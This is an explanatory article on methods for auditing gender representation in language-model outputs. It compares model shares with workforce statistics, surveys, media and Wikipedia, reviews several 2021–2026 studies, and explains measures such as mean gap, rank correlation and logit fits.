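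Public opinion is a useful reference for places without good statistics. For an English-speaking user in Nairobi who asks for a story about a secretary, Kazemi and colleagues' Kenyan survey is a better guide than American figures. But the researchers found no comparable official data for Kenya or Nigeria, so they could not check the occupational scores there. They did compare the scores for household tasks with other surveys, and found a correlation of 0.94 across eight comparisons from all four countries. This is some evidence that people's answers about housework were accurate, but it doesn't test their answers about jobs.

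An auditor also has to convert ratings to percentages before calculating a gap. The ratings that Bas used date from 2003 and run from 1 (mostly female) to 7 (mostly male). If 1 means 100 percent women and 7 means 0 percent, a job rated 2 has 83 percent women. If 1 means 90 percent and 7 means 10 percent, the same job has 77 percent. Opinion ratings are therefore safer for checking order agreement, which needs only a ranking of jobs, than for measuring the size of a gap.

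### Films and written text

An auditor could compare a model that writes scripts with film and television characters. In figures that Kazemi and colleagues collected from earlier studies, women were 29.6 percent of the doctors in American prime-time television and 21.9 percent in family films. In a set of films from several countries, they were 15.7 percent of a group that combined doctors with managers in healthcare and pharmaceuticals. If users asked a model for film scripts about a doctor and 16 percent of the doctors in those scripts were women, that share would almost exactly match the international films but be nearly 30 points below the share among doctors in the American workforce. Comparing a model with films can show whether it reproduces screenwriters' habits, but those habits may be what the auditor wants to examine.

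Shares in written text are even harder to interpret. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* lists 29.2 percent women among chief executives in the labour statistics, 91.5 percent in Wikipedia and 69.1 percent on Reddit. For nurses, the figures are 88.1, 57.9 and 32.7 percent. The text shares for chief executives are probably so high because writers often specify that a chief executive is a woman and rarely that one is a man. Wikipedia does not cover roughly ten times as many female chief executives as male ones. An auditor who wants a reference share from text therefore needs to count the people in it, including those whose gender is clear only from a name or pronoun.

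### Prominent members of a profession

Winners of professional awards may be a fairer reference than the workforce for the people an encyclopedia names. In *Quantifying the Gap*, Zhang and Terveen (2021) compared Wikidata's entries on Americans born from 1950 onwards with both groups. Wikidata is a database that supplies facts to Wikipedia.

The difficulty of matching job titles to labour categories limited the study. Of the 133 professions with more than 100 people in the data, only seven corresponded to exactly one American labour category. A single category for athletes, coaches and umpires covered 42 of Wikidata's professions. The researchers settled on chemists, psychologists, sociologists, computer scientists and economists, and collected the awards that each field's main American society had given since 1980.

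Women made up a much smaller share of both the award winners and the people in Wikidata than of the workforce. The difference between Wikidata and the award winners was not statistically significant. Zhang and Terveen concluded that, in these fields, Wikidata was no more biased than the professions' own judgements of who is notable, but they did not claim that those judgements were fair.

With only five professions, however, the test could have missed a real difference. The age groups also differ, because the Wikidata sample excludes people born before 1950 and the award winners include some, such as Tony Hoare (born in 1934), who won the Turing Award in 1980. Older generations of scientists had fewer women, so the comparison probably makes Wikidata look better than it would against award winners of the same age.

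Award winners are a sensible reference when someone asks a model to name important chemists. The workforce share is a better reference for a story about a chemist who tests water samples for a city, because few such chemists win national prizes.

### Which country to use

Most audits use American figures, largely for convenience. Kirk and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons for using them in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first was that most of the model's training sources were American, and the second was that no other major country published figures by gender, ethnicity and detailed occupation. The first reason concerns where patterns in a model's output may come from and has little to do with the people who use it. The second is weaker for an audit of gender alone, which does not need data on ethnicity.

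The choice of country can reverse a result. In Kazemi and colleagues' survey, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indian respondents associated them with men. If half of the secretaries in a model's stories were women, that share would probably be below the American figure and above the Indian one. Jobs that seem similar may also not match across languages. *Is She Even Relevant?* puts the share of women for the Dutch "boekhouder" at 75.3 percent and translates the word as "accountant", but it is closer to "bookkeeper". Comparing that share with the one for American accountants would mix a difference between countries with a difference between jobs.

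The language of a prompt does not show which country the user is from either. Of the 260 Kenyan respondents, 140 chose to answer in English. An auditor who assumed that English prompts came from Americans would misidentify users like them.

One alternative is a world average. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used global figures, mainly from the International Labour Organization, alongside American ones. The researchers had four language models look up the figures and took the median after finding little variation between the models. But models can agree because they repeat the same mistake, so auditors should check such figures against the original tables. A world average also doesn't describe any actual labour market. If it weights countries by their number of workers, the most populous ones largely determine it.

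The cleanest solution is to name a country in the prompt and use that country's figures. But many real requests don't name a country, and an audit that always names one will miss the model's defaults. For prompts without a country, the auditor can calculate the gap against several workforces and report whether its direction stays the same.

Gadhia and colleagues found more women in a model's stories than in the American workforce for most jobs. They cite a 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon that compared other models with Swiss labour statistics and also found a lean towards female characters. The models and jobs may differ too much for a close comparison, but the similar results make it less likely that the lean comes only from using American figures.

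## Which model outputs correspond to titles, images and named people

The Wikipedia audit recorded the form of each article's title, the people in its pictures and the people named in its text. A chatbot's answer has no title and usually no pictures, so an auditor needs prompts that produce comparable outputs. The table pairs each feature of an article with a model output. The last two rows list outputs that have no counterpart in articles about jobs.

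| Wikipedia article | Model output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the title | Form of the job title in an answer, when the request leaves it open | Proposal |
| Redirect from a female to a male title | Masculine wording after a request that uses the female title | Tried with test sentences, a proposal for ordinary questions |
| Pictures | Pictures from an image generator | Tried |
| Real people in the text | Real people a model lists on request | Proposal |
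| None | Invented workers in stories, scripts and profiles | Tried often |
| None | Answers to a direct question about who does the job | Tried often |

### Titles and redirects

Readers who typed "Journalistin" into German Wikipedia arrived at the masculine "Journalist". A chatbot would do something similar if it used masculine forms to answer a question about a "Journalistin". An auditor can test for this by giving a model a female title and checking whether the text that follows stays feminine.

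Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, ran such a test in German with 60 occupations. In one item, a female vet ("die Tierärztin") says that ___ does not work at weekends. They filled the gap with "er" (he), "sie" (she) and two newly coined neutral pronouns in turn, and counted the version with the highest probability under a model as that model's choice. All seven models almost always chose "sie" after a female title and "er" after a male one.

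Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers inserted sentences about a second person with a different pronoun. Most errors repeated that person's pronoun. For one small German model, these made up 86 percent of errors after one inserted sentence and 95 percent after two. The models did as well with "sie" as with "er", so they seem to have confused the two people rather than defaulted to the masculine.

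*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) let German models continue a text freely. The models followed feminine nouns with feminine wording and masculine nouns mostly with masculine wording, though sometimes with neutral wording. But when the researchers compared probabilities instead, they found a strong masculine bias. They suspect that the models were largely repeating the wording of the prompt.

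In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had nine open models complete sentences about workers, such as "la farmacista è considerata" (the female pharmacist is considered). The Italian prompts used masculine, feminine or neutral job titles, while the English prompts signalled gender with "he", "she" or "they". Two annotators checked 4,500 completions across both languages.

No model changed the gender of a masculine subject. In Italian, the models changed about 9 percent of the feminine subjects and about a quarter of the neutral ones, and roughly nine in ten of these changes were to the masculine. The Italian rate for feminine subjects ranged from zero for one version of Google's Gemma to 25 percent for one version of Mistral, while the English rate rounded to zero. The paper gives an overall rate of 36.6 percent for Italian, but its detailed table implies 11 or 12 percent,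 since the masculine, feminine and neutral samples were equal in size.

Some completions did not treat the job title as referring to a person. On average, 12.3 percent of completions for feminine Italian titles treated the title as an abstract entity, such as a business, and 6.7 percent as an object, compared with 1.9 and 3.3 percent for masculine titles. Casula and colleagues point out that Italian words for tools and machines often have the same endings as female job titles. "Lavatrice", for example, looks like a title for a woman who washes things but means a washing machine. An audit that checked only for masculine pronouns would miss these cases.

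The nine models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and are old by late 2026, so current chatbots may have lower error rates. The experiment also measures only whether a model keeps a gender it was given. Wikipedia's editors had to choose a title themselves, so the comparable request is one that lets the model choose the form.

An auditor could describe a job in German without its title, for instance as that of a person who researches and writes news, and ask the model what the occupation is called. The answers could be sorted into the categories from the Wikipedia audit: masculine ("Journalist"), feminine ("Journalistin"), and neutral or double forms. The auditor could then test whether the choice of form follows the share of women in the job. For titles, the auditor could use the list in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, which links both forms of German titles, such as "Landwirt" and "Landwirtin"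 for a farmer, to official occupational groups.

The scoring should separate statements about one person from statements about the profession. If someone asks what a "Journalistin" (female journalist) does and the answer begins "Journalisten recherchieren" (journalists research), the model has used the generic masculine, which is ordinary German. Calling a particular woman "er" (he) is a mistake.

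A company that offers a chatbot can also change the form with a standing instruction that users may never see. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) tested one for German. The instruction was to prefer neutral endings such as "-kraft" and "-personal", to use an asterisk ("Manager\*innen") where no neutral word exists, and to avoid "sie" and "er" for people in general. As scored by a language model, instructions of this kind reduced unfounded assumptions about gender in every language tested. Like the talk-page agreement on Wikipedia, such an instruction sets the form for all jobs regardless of who does them, so an auditor needs to know which instructions were active.

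### Images

A text audit has no pictures to count and can leave images out. An auditor who wants to include them can give job titles to an image generator. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) does this with German titles in the generic masculine and in gender-fair forms, which tests titles and pictures together. It cites research in which children saw typically male jobs as more accessible when the description used both the male and female forms.

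The Wikipedia audit's counting rules would also work for generated pictures. The cause of a gap would be harder to locate, because many chatbots rewrite a user's request before passing it to a separate image generator, and either program could have introduced the gender.

### Real people and invented workers

The people named in the German article on journalists were real. The closest equivalent for a model is a request for a list, such as ten important German journalists. A story about a journalist usually contains an invented one. An auditor should count real and invented people separately because the two groups need different reference shares.

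An audit of lists could follow much of the Wikipedia method, looking up each person's gender in a database such as Wikidata. The auditor should check names without an entry more closely, because models sometimes make people up. Repeated requests will also return the same few celebrities many times, so the auditor should report both women's share of all mentions and their share of distinct people. If every list included the same famous woman and nine new men, women would be 10 percent of the mentions but a much smaller share of the people.

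Researchers have mostly studied invented workers, as Gadhia and colleagues did with their 300-word narratives. Such stories can cover any job, including jobs in which no one is famous.

### Direct questions and generated media

An auditor can also ask a model who usually does a job. Kazemi and colleagues tested whether the answers match what the same model writes when it has to put someone in the job. Five of the eight models they used were general ones (GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta, and Mistral Small). The others were Sarvam-M, UlizaLlama3 and N-ATLaS, which their developers had adapted for languages of India, Kenya and Nigeria.

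The researchers asked the direct questions about the same 22 occupations and household roles as in their four-country survey. Each model answered in a sentence or two, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored each answer on the survey's scale from −2 (men) to +2 (women).

For open generation, the team asked the models for media about a person in the same role, such as a script for a short video featuring an American person working as a medical doctor. They wrote five prompts for each of five types of media (short videos, long videos, podcasts, films and images) and ran every model twice at a temperature of 0.3. GPT-4o-mini then identified the main character's gender, with a woman scored as +2, a man as −2 and anything else as 0. The prompts were in English for all four countries, and also in Hindi for India, Swahili for Kenya, and Hausa and Yoruba for Nigeria.

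The main analysis covers 37,707 responses. The five general models' direct answers tracked local perceptions closely, with a mean correlation of 0.81 between their scores and the survey. In generated media, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight models, and the scores shifted towards men by 0.72 (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). The scale spans four points from all men to all women, so this shift equals 18 percentage points. For the five general models, the average share of men rose from 44 percent in direct answers to 66 percent in media. Kazemi and colleagues compare the share in media with about 75 percent in studies of film and television.

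Six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men, by between 0.52 (GPT-5.1) and 1.09 (the oldest Llama model). Sarvam-M also shifted towards men, but by less, and the shift was not significant. UlizaLlama3 shifted 0.26 towards women, which narrowly missed significance. Its developers had trained it further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, which may explain the difference.

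The overall figure includes household tasks such as shopping for groceries. The 12 occupations alone have an average shift of 0.56, or 14 percentage points, and they differ widely. The table converts some occupations' scores into shares of women, treating "most often women" as 75 percent women and media without a clear gender as 50 percent women.

| Occupation | Women in direct answers | Women in generated media |
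|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | 93% | 62% |
| Hairdresser | 84% | 62% |
| Cook | 79% | 27% |
| Secretary | 74% | 63% |
| Waiter or bartender | 37% | 15% |
| Medical doctor | 30% | 42% |
| Engineer | 18% | 24% |
| Legislator | 14% | 34% |

The figure for cooks may be unreliable because the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer". But the shift towards men is also large for several other roles.

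The outputs for doctors, engineers and legislators shifted towards women. The researchers explain this by saying that the direct answers for these roles were already so male that they had little room to shift further towards men. That may be true of legislators, but doctors had plenty of room at 30 percent women, and waiters started from a similar share and did shift towards men. All seven roles that shifted towards women involve expertise, authority or money, including household roles such as earning the family's income and making its key decisions. Prestige may therefore matter more than how much room a role had to shift, though seven roles are too few to establish this.

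The size of the overall shift also depends on how the direct answers are scored. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with other scorers lowered the shift to between 0.42 and 0.58. When the team converted the direct answers to the same three values as the media, the shift was 0.54 and borderline significant (p = 0.053 in the stricter test). The direction stayed the same every time, so it is better supported than the figure of 0.72.

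### Differences between languages

Most of the shift came from prompts in local languages. The table covers all 22 roles.

| Country and language | Women in direct answers | Women in generated media | Shift on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 49.5% | 15.6% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 60.9% | 28.1% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 53.4% | 37.6% | −0.64 |
| United States, English | 58.9% | 48.7% | −0.44 |
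| Nigeria, Hausa | 59.2% | 49.7% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 55.1% | 48.7% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 57.0% | 48.7% | −0.30 |
| India, English | 53.4% | 48.7% | −0.23 |

The last four shifts were not statistically significant. The shift was significantly larger in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili than in English for the same country, but not in Hausa. An auditor who tested only English prompts about India would therefore miss most of the shift in Hindi outputs.

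Some of the differences may come from the prompts' grammar. In the paper's sample Hindi prompt, the word for "person" is grammatically masculine and the verb agrees with it, which could suggest a man. Grammar cannot explain all the differences, since Yoruba has no grammatical gender and shows almost as large a shift. The sample Hausa prompt is about several Nigerians working as doctors, while the others are about one person. A story about a group scores 0, so the plural may have hidden a shift in Hausa.

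In the English results, the share of women in generated media is 48.7 percent for all four nationalities. Separate samples would rarely agree so closely, so the analysis may have pooled the English outputs. If it did, these figures cannot show whether naming a country in English changes the characters' gender.

### Instructions to correct the shift

Kazemi and colleagues also repeated the media prompts with one of three added instructions. These were to provide diverse and balanced representation across genders, not to default to a male protagonist, and to match the actual demographics of people in the role in that country.

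With the request for balance and the instruction against a male default, every model except UlizaLlama3 overshot towards women. GPT-5.1's correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the request and to −0.09 with the instruction. With 22 roles, neither value differs clearly from zero, so the order of the roles was no longer related to local perceptions. The request for realistic demographics avoided the overshoot, but it changed the correlations by between −0.19 and +0.01, so it did not reliably improve them.

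The experiment had no control instruction on an unrelated subject, so some of the change could come from adding any sentence to the prompt. An auditor should still report corrective instructions as separate conditions, since one sentence can reverse the direction of a gap.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

Many published tests of gender bias measure the probability of a single word after a fragment such as "nurse is", rather than using direct questions or stories. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such a test predicts what models write in more realistic tasks.

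In their short test, they gave a model each of 40 job titles followed by "is", then added up the probabilities of male next words, such as "he" and "boy", and separately those of female next words. They scaled the two sums to add up to 1, giving m for male words and f for female words. The realistic tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of a typical product user with that job, and a short exercise for people learning English. For these tasks, m and f were the shares of texts about men and women, based on at least 30 texts per job and task.

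The researchers then calculated three scores, each averaged over the jobs:

- Neutrality is the size of the difference between m and f, ignoring its direction.
- Skew is m − f. Because m and f add up to 1, a skew of 0.2 means that women's average share is 40 percent.
- Stereotype is the share of the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, minus the share of the other gender.

Comparing the short test with three realistic tasks on three scores (neutrality, skew and stereotype) gave nine rank correlations, which averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. For example, the short test rated the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models as the least biased on all three scores, but that model was the least biased in only three of the nine realistic comparisons, as often as chance would predict. Correlations among the realistic tasks were also weak, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18.

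The study included nine models, but the researchers could run the short test on only seven, because the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral did not supply the word probabilities. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. A moderate relationship is therefore still possible, especially for skew, where two of the three correlations were above 0.5. But the results do show that nobody should assume a short test can replace a test with stories, or that a test with stories can replace one with user profiles. Lum and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where people will use it.

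An auditor comparing model outputs with workforce figures should choose the output format before looking at the results. A company that uses a model to write children's stories should audit children's stories. A general audit can include several formats, but it should report a separate model share for each, because an average over direct answers, stories and profiles would depend on how many prompts of each kind the auditor wrote.

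### Reading gender from a text

A direct answer states the worker's gender, but in a story an auditor has to infer it. Pronouns are the easiest clue to count. Lum and colleagues classified a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male and as female otherwise, and dropped texts without gendered pronouns. This rule is easy to apply, but it counts everyone's pronouns, so it classifies a female surgeon as a man if the story mostly describes her male patient. Ties count as female, which slightly raises the share of women.

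First names can help identify a character's gender when the text has no pronouns. In the Wikipedia audit, the genders listed in first-name dictionaries rarely differed from those in the linked biographies. Invented characters have no biographies to check against. The dictionary also has to fit the story's setting, because the same name can suggest different genders in different countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

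A second language model can identify the worker from the whole text before classifying their gender. Kazemi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to identify whether a text had a single main character and, if so, that character's gender. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 160 outputs. Both named a specific gender in only 71 cases, and GPT-4o-mini's label matched theirs in 69 of these (97 percent).

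The method did worse when deciding whether there was a gender to report. Its macro-averaged F1 score over the whole procedure was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. For each category, F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of true cases that the labels catch, and the macro average is the mean across categories. The two people also agreed on only 83 percent of the outputs. An accuracy figure that covers only the clear cases can therefore greatly overstate how well a method works.

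Translation adds another source of error. The annotators read the outputs in English, but Swahili and Yoruba pronouns do not distinguish between women and men, so a translator has to add "he" or "she". If the translator chose "he", the annotators would take the worker to be a man. Auditors can avoid this by hiring annotators who read the original language.

### Neutral and first-person outputs

How an auditor counts texts that never give the worker a gender can change the result of an audit. Suppose that out of 100 stories about a journalist, 36 are about a woman, 24 are about a man and 40 leave the gender open. If the auditor drops the open stories, the model share is 36 out of 60, or 60 percent. If each open story counts as half a story about a woman, the share is 56 percent. If the open stories stay in the total but don't count as stories about a woman, it is 36 percent. The gap from the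 American reference share of 41.1 percent is +18.9 points under the first rule and −5.1 points under the last.

Counting "they" in the total can change women's share substantially. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 models short openings about a friend's job, hobbies or character and counted the pronouns that followed. In the prompts about hobbies and character, Microsoft's Phi-3 used "he" for 34 percent, "she" for 31 percent and "they" for 34 percent. Women's share is therefore 48 percent if "they" is excluded and 31 percent if it is included. For jobs, Claude 4 used "she" for 72 percent, "he" for 26 percent and "they" for 2 percent, so including "they" hardly changes women's share. Shan and colleagues left "they" out of their fairness score because it was so common that it would have skewed the results.

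Kazemi and colleagues scored unclear cases as 0, which has the same effect as counting each one as half a woman. Dropping refusals, stories about groups and other unusable outputs only moved the shift from 0.72 to 0.74. But that check removed just 1,444 responses. In the sample of 160, at least one annotator found no specific gender in more than half of the outputs, so many stories with a single main character of unstated gender may have remained after the check.

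Dropping neutral outputs is the best rule for a comparison with the workforce, because official figures also divide workers into women and men. The auditor should publish the neutral share for each job next to the model share. If a model leaves gender open in 5 percent of its stories about nurses and 60 percent of those about engineers, the engineer figure is based on an atypical 40 percent of the stories. The auditor should also count singular "they" separately where possible, because it may refer to a non-binary character or to someone whose gender the story leaves open.

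An auditor can reduce the number of neutral outputs by requesting details that indicate gender. Lum and colleagues request user profiles that include a name and gender, and language exercises that contain many third-person pronouns. These requests make the texts easier to classify, but they may also draw the model's attention to gender.

In first-person texts, such as podcast monologues, the grammar may not show the speaker's gender. The English sentence "I arrived at the newsroom at six" does not, while the Italian "sono arrivata" (I arrived) shows that the speaker is a woman. The auditor should count the English speaker as neutral unless a name or another detail indicates the speaker's gender. If the auditor asks the model afterwards whether the speaker was a woman, the answer may have no basis in the original text.

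## Measuring the gap between model outputs and the workforce

Once auditors have a model share for every job on the list, they still have to compare those shares with those in the workforce. Researchers do this with averages, rankings or a fitted line, and their choice of method can change what they conclude about the same outputs.

### Gaps and rankings

Let m be the model share for an occupation, r the reference share and g = m − r the gap. The mean gap over n occupations is

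mean gap = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n.

Positive and negative gaps cancel out in this average. Suppose women hold 20 percent of the jobs in one occupation and 80 percent in another, but a model's stories show 5 and 95 percent. The gaps are −15 and +15 percentage points, so their mean is zero. An auditor therefore also needs the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which is 15 points here. This summarizes the error better but does not show its direction.

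For order agreement, an auditor can use Spearman's rank correlation, as Zagovora and colleagues did. If d is the difference between an occupation's rank by r and its rank by m, and there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Some researchers use Kendall's tau instead. This is the share of occupation pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Tau is usually closer to zero than ρ for the same data, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a ρ from another.

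### Separating a general shift from exaggeration

A model might add women to every job alike, stretch the differences between jobs, or do both. To tell these apart, an auditor can fit a line to the logits of the shares. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). It is zero at 50 percent, negative below that and positive above it. The line is

logit(m) = a + b × logit(r).

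The intercept a shows a general shift. In a job that women and men share equally, logit(r) is zero, so the model share on the line depends only on a. If a is positive, women are more than half of the workers in the outputs for such a job.

The outputs exaggerate the gender differences between jobs if the slope b is above 1 and shrink them if it is below 1. If b is 1, the odds that a worker is a woman are exp(a) times as high in the outputs as in the workforce for every job.

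Percentage points are a poor scale for measuring this gap because shares cannot go below 0 or above 100. If a is 1.58 and b is 1, the odds that a worker is a woman are almost five times as high in the outputs as in the workforce for every job. This same change in odds raises the share of women from 45 to 80 percent in one job, a gap of 35 points, but from 87 to 97 percent in another, a gap of only 10.

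### A worked example

The following figures are invented.

| Women in the workforce | Women in the outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | −2 |
| 16% | 40% | +24 |
| 45% | 80% | +35 |
| 73% | 95% | +22 |
| 87% | 99% | +12 |

The gaps add up to 91, so the mean gap is +18.2 points. The jobs rank in the same order in both columns, so every d is zero and ρ is 1.

The auditor converts each share to its logit before fitting the line. For the second job, logit(0.16) is −1.66 and logit(0.40) is −0.41. An ordinary least-squares fit to all five pairs gives a ≈ 1.58 and b ≈ 1.64. Where women hold 50 percent of the jobs, the line therefore gives a model share of 1/(1 + exp(−1.58)), or 83 percent.

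Researchers could reach three different but correct conclusions about this model, depending on the measure they used. The mean gap would show too many women in the outputs. Order agreement would show that the usual stereotypes are intact, since the most male jobs in the workforce are still the most male in the outputs. The fitted line would show that the outputs exaggerate the gender differences between jobs.

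Even with a slope b above 1, a male-dominated job can still have a higher share of women in the outputs than in the labour-market statistics. The job with 16 percent women has 40 percent in the outputs, because the general shift towards women outweighs the stretching there. On the fitted line, the model share falls below the reference share only where logit(r) is less than −a/(b − 1), which here means jobs with fewer than about 8 percent women.

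The choice of scale also affects how large the exaggeration looks. A straight line through the raw percentages has a slope of about 1.10, so most of it seems to disappear, but that line also predicts an impossible 110 percent women for the last job.

Another difficulty arises when every worker in a job has the same gender in the outputs, because the logit of 0 or 100 percent is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a story to each gender's count. If all 75 stories about a nurse are about women, the odds become 75.5 to 0.5 and the logit is about 5.0. If all 10,000 stories are about women, the logit is about 9.9. The slope then depends partly on how many stories the auditor collected. A logistic regression on the counts of women and men doesn't need this adjustment.

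Temperature also affects the line. In the simplest case, where the worker's gender depends on a single draw between "she" and "he", halving the temperature doubles both a and b. A model with a slope of 1 at a temperature of 1 would have a slope of 2 at a temperature of 0.5. Auditors should therefore compare slopes only between outputs generated at the same temperature.

### Early comparisons with the workforce

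Some early audits worked in the opposite direction, specifying a gender in the prompt and recording the job the model generated. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings about a man or a woman who "works as a". They found that for most jobs the gender skew in the outputs resembled the skew in American labour statistics, and that where the two differed, the outputs tended to be closer to an even split. Because the researchers set the numbers of women and men in the prompts, this design could not show whether GPT-2 would write about too few women when the prompt left gender open.

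Comparisons with the workforce depend on whether the prompt gives a gender and asks for a job, or the reverse. For *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked for profiles of people whose first names implied a gender. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 95.2 percent of the men and 22.2 percent of the women as engineers. With equal numbers of male and female names, women would be 19 percent of these engineers, almost exactly their share of American architecture and engineering jobs. The match would be accidental, since far fewer than 95 percent of men are engineers. Wang and colleagues did not compare the jobs with workforce figures, which they considered hard to obtain for this purpose.

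Kotek and colleagues (2023) tested language models on sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", for instance, "she" could be either person. The models were three to six times as likely to choose the job that fitted the stereotype for the pronoun, a stronger association than would be expected from the labour statistics.

Part of that strength may come from the task. Suppose women make up 55 percent of the workers in one job and 45 percent in another. If nothing else in the sentence shows who "she" is, the first job is the better guess. A model that always guessed this way would turn a 10-point difference into a 100-to-0 split. The test is therefore good evidence that models use gender associations to interpret pronouns, but weaker evidence about how many women they would write into a set of stories.

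### Stories with more women than the workforce

Later audits used prompts that didn't specify gender. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that asked for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given job. The researchers collected 75 stories for each of 106 jobs from each of ten OpenAI, Google and Meta models at default settings. They used software to infer gender from the character's name and excluded names that it rated as almost exactly neutral. The software matched their hand labels in 98.8 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

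All ten models overrepresented women relative to the American workforce. The mean gap ranged from +14.0 percentage points for the smallest Gemma 2 model to +29.2 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, and was +19.0 for GPT-4o. Across the models, women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 of the 106 jobs, while men did so in only 5. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar lean toward women in OLMo 3's stories for all but the most male-dominated jobs.

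Chen and colleagues also ran their test on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Men were the main characters in 82.0 percent of its stories, so language models do not always lean female, even with this prompt.

The models still ranked the jobs by gender in a conventional order. The researchers compared this order with the labour statistics and with ratings from 2003, in which people judged how male or female each job was. Kendall's tau was higher for the ratings in all ten models, averaging 0.65 against 0.56 for the labour data. Ignoring ties, the models on average put about 82 percent of job pairs in the same order as the ratings and about 78 percent in the same order as the workforce.

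Those percentages are close, and the way job titles were matched may explain some of the difference. For example, the ratings have separate values for "writer" and "author", while the labour statistics have one category for both. Shared categories make the workforce ranking less precise and could make it look like a worse match. Still, the ratings matched better in every model, which supports the authors' conclusion that the order follows stereotypes slightly more closely than employment.

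This result is compatible with that of Bas, who found that OpenAI models were closer to labour statistics than to people's ratings. Bas measured how far apart the shares of women were, whereas this result concerns the order of the jobs, which was closer to the ratings. By Bas's measure, the models' stories were also closer to the labour data, showing on average 21 percentage points more women than the labour data and 26 points more than the ratings.

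The stories' ranking of jobs by gender share was much closer to the workforce ranking than that of the German Wikipedia articles. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, the stories' tau of 0.56 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.76. The Spearman correlation for Wikipedia's pictures was 0.34. Some of the difference is due to the amount of data, since 75 stories per job give a far more stable ranking than two or three pictures per article. The rest could reflect differences in the countries, the jobs or the kind of material.

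### Profiles from four models

*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), since retitled *Generating the Modal Worker*, uses a much larger set of outputs. The team asked four models for profiles of US workers in 41 jobs. Each profile had fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography, so nobody had to infer the worker's gender.

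The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per job from OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral AI. They collected 1,000 per job from DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model. They report a total of more than 1.5 million profiles, although these numbers give about 1.27 million. They took the reference shares from the American workforce figures for 2023.

Averaged over the 41 jobs, the share of women was somewhat higher in the profiles than in the workforce. Women were most overrepresented in professions such as engineer, software developer, author and biologist, and men in manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician.

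In the latest version, van der Linden and colleagues emphasise that the models mostly gave each occupation one dominant gender. They call this "modal" generation, after the statistical term for the most common value. If a model always describes the most typical truck driver, each profile is plausible, but 10,000 of them may not include any women. They propose comparing requests for "a typical" engineer with requests for "a random" one to see whether the wording brings the gender mix closer to that of the workforce.

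To separate shift from exaggeration, the team fitted a curve and read the shift at the median job, where women hold about 36 percent of the jobs. The curve is

logit(m) = α + β(r − 0.36),

where r is the plain share, between 0 and 1, instead of its logit. This makes β hard to interpret. The paper treats 1 as the value for no exaggeration, but that is true only when both sides are logits. On this scale, even a model that matched the workforce exactly would have a slope of at least 4, because logit(r) rises by at least 4 for each unit of r.

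The fitted slopes were 6.8 for Gemini, 14.9 for GPT-4, 19.4 for Mistral and 27.6 for DeepSeek. The paper converts them to deviations from parity of +0.05, +0.17, +0.18 and +0.19, which makes the last three models look almost identical. Putting the coefficients back into the curve makes the models easier to compare.

| Model | Reported shift at 36% women | Fitted share at 20% | Fitted share at 50% | Fitted share at 80% |
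|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10.7 points | 7% | 88% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.1 points | 1% | 97% | over 99% |
| Mistral Medium | +6.9 points | 3% | 92% | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −7.6 points | 12% | 51% | 89% |

Exaggeration is strong in three of the models and mild in Gemini. The table also shows that whether a model has too few or too many women depends on the share of women in the job. In jobs with 20 percent women, all four models have too few. In jobs with 50 percent, three have far too many and Gemini is almost exactly right. Gemini's reported shortfall of 7.6 points applies to jobs near the median and would become an excess of 9 points in jobs with 80 percent women.

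Pooling the four models gave a shift of −6.1 points, although three of them had positive shifts and the simple average of the four is +4.8. The first version of the paper interprets the pooled figure as underrepresentation of women at the median job, but the conclusion of the latest version describes women as overrepresented.

The fitting method is the likely cause. The team used a robust regression, which gives less weight to jobs with an unusually strong influence on the curve, so the pooled fit may rely on different jobs from the separate fits. For Gemini, the paper's ordinary regression gives a fitted share of 37 percent at the median job, which changes its shift from −7.6 to +1.4 points.

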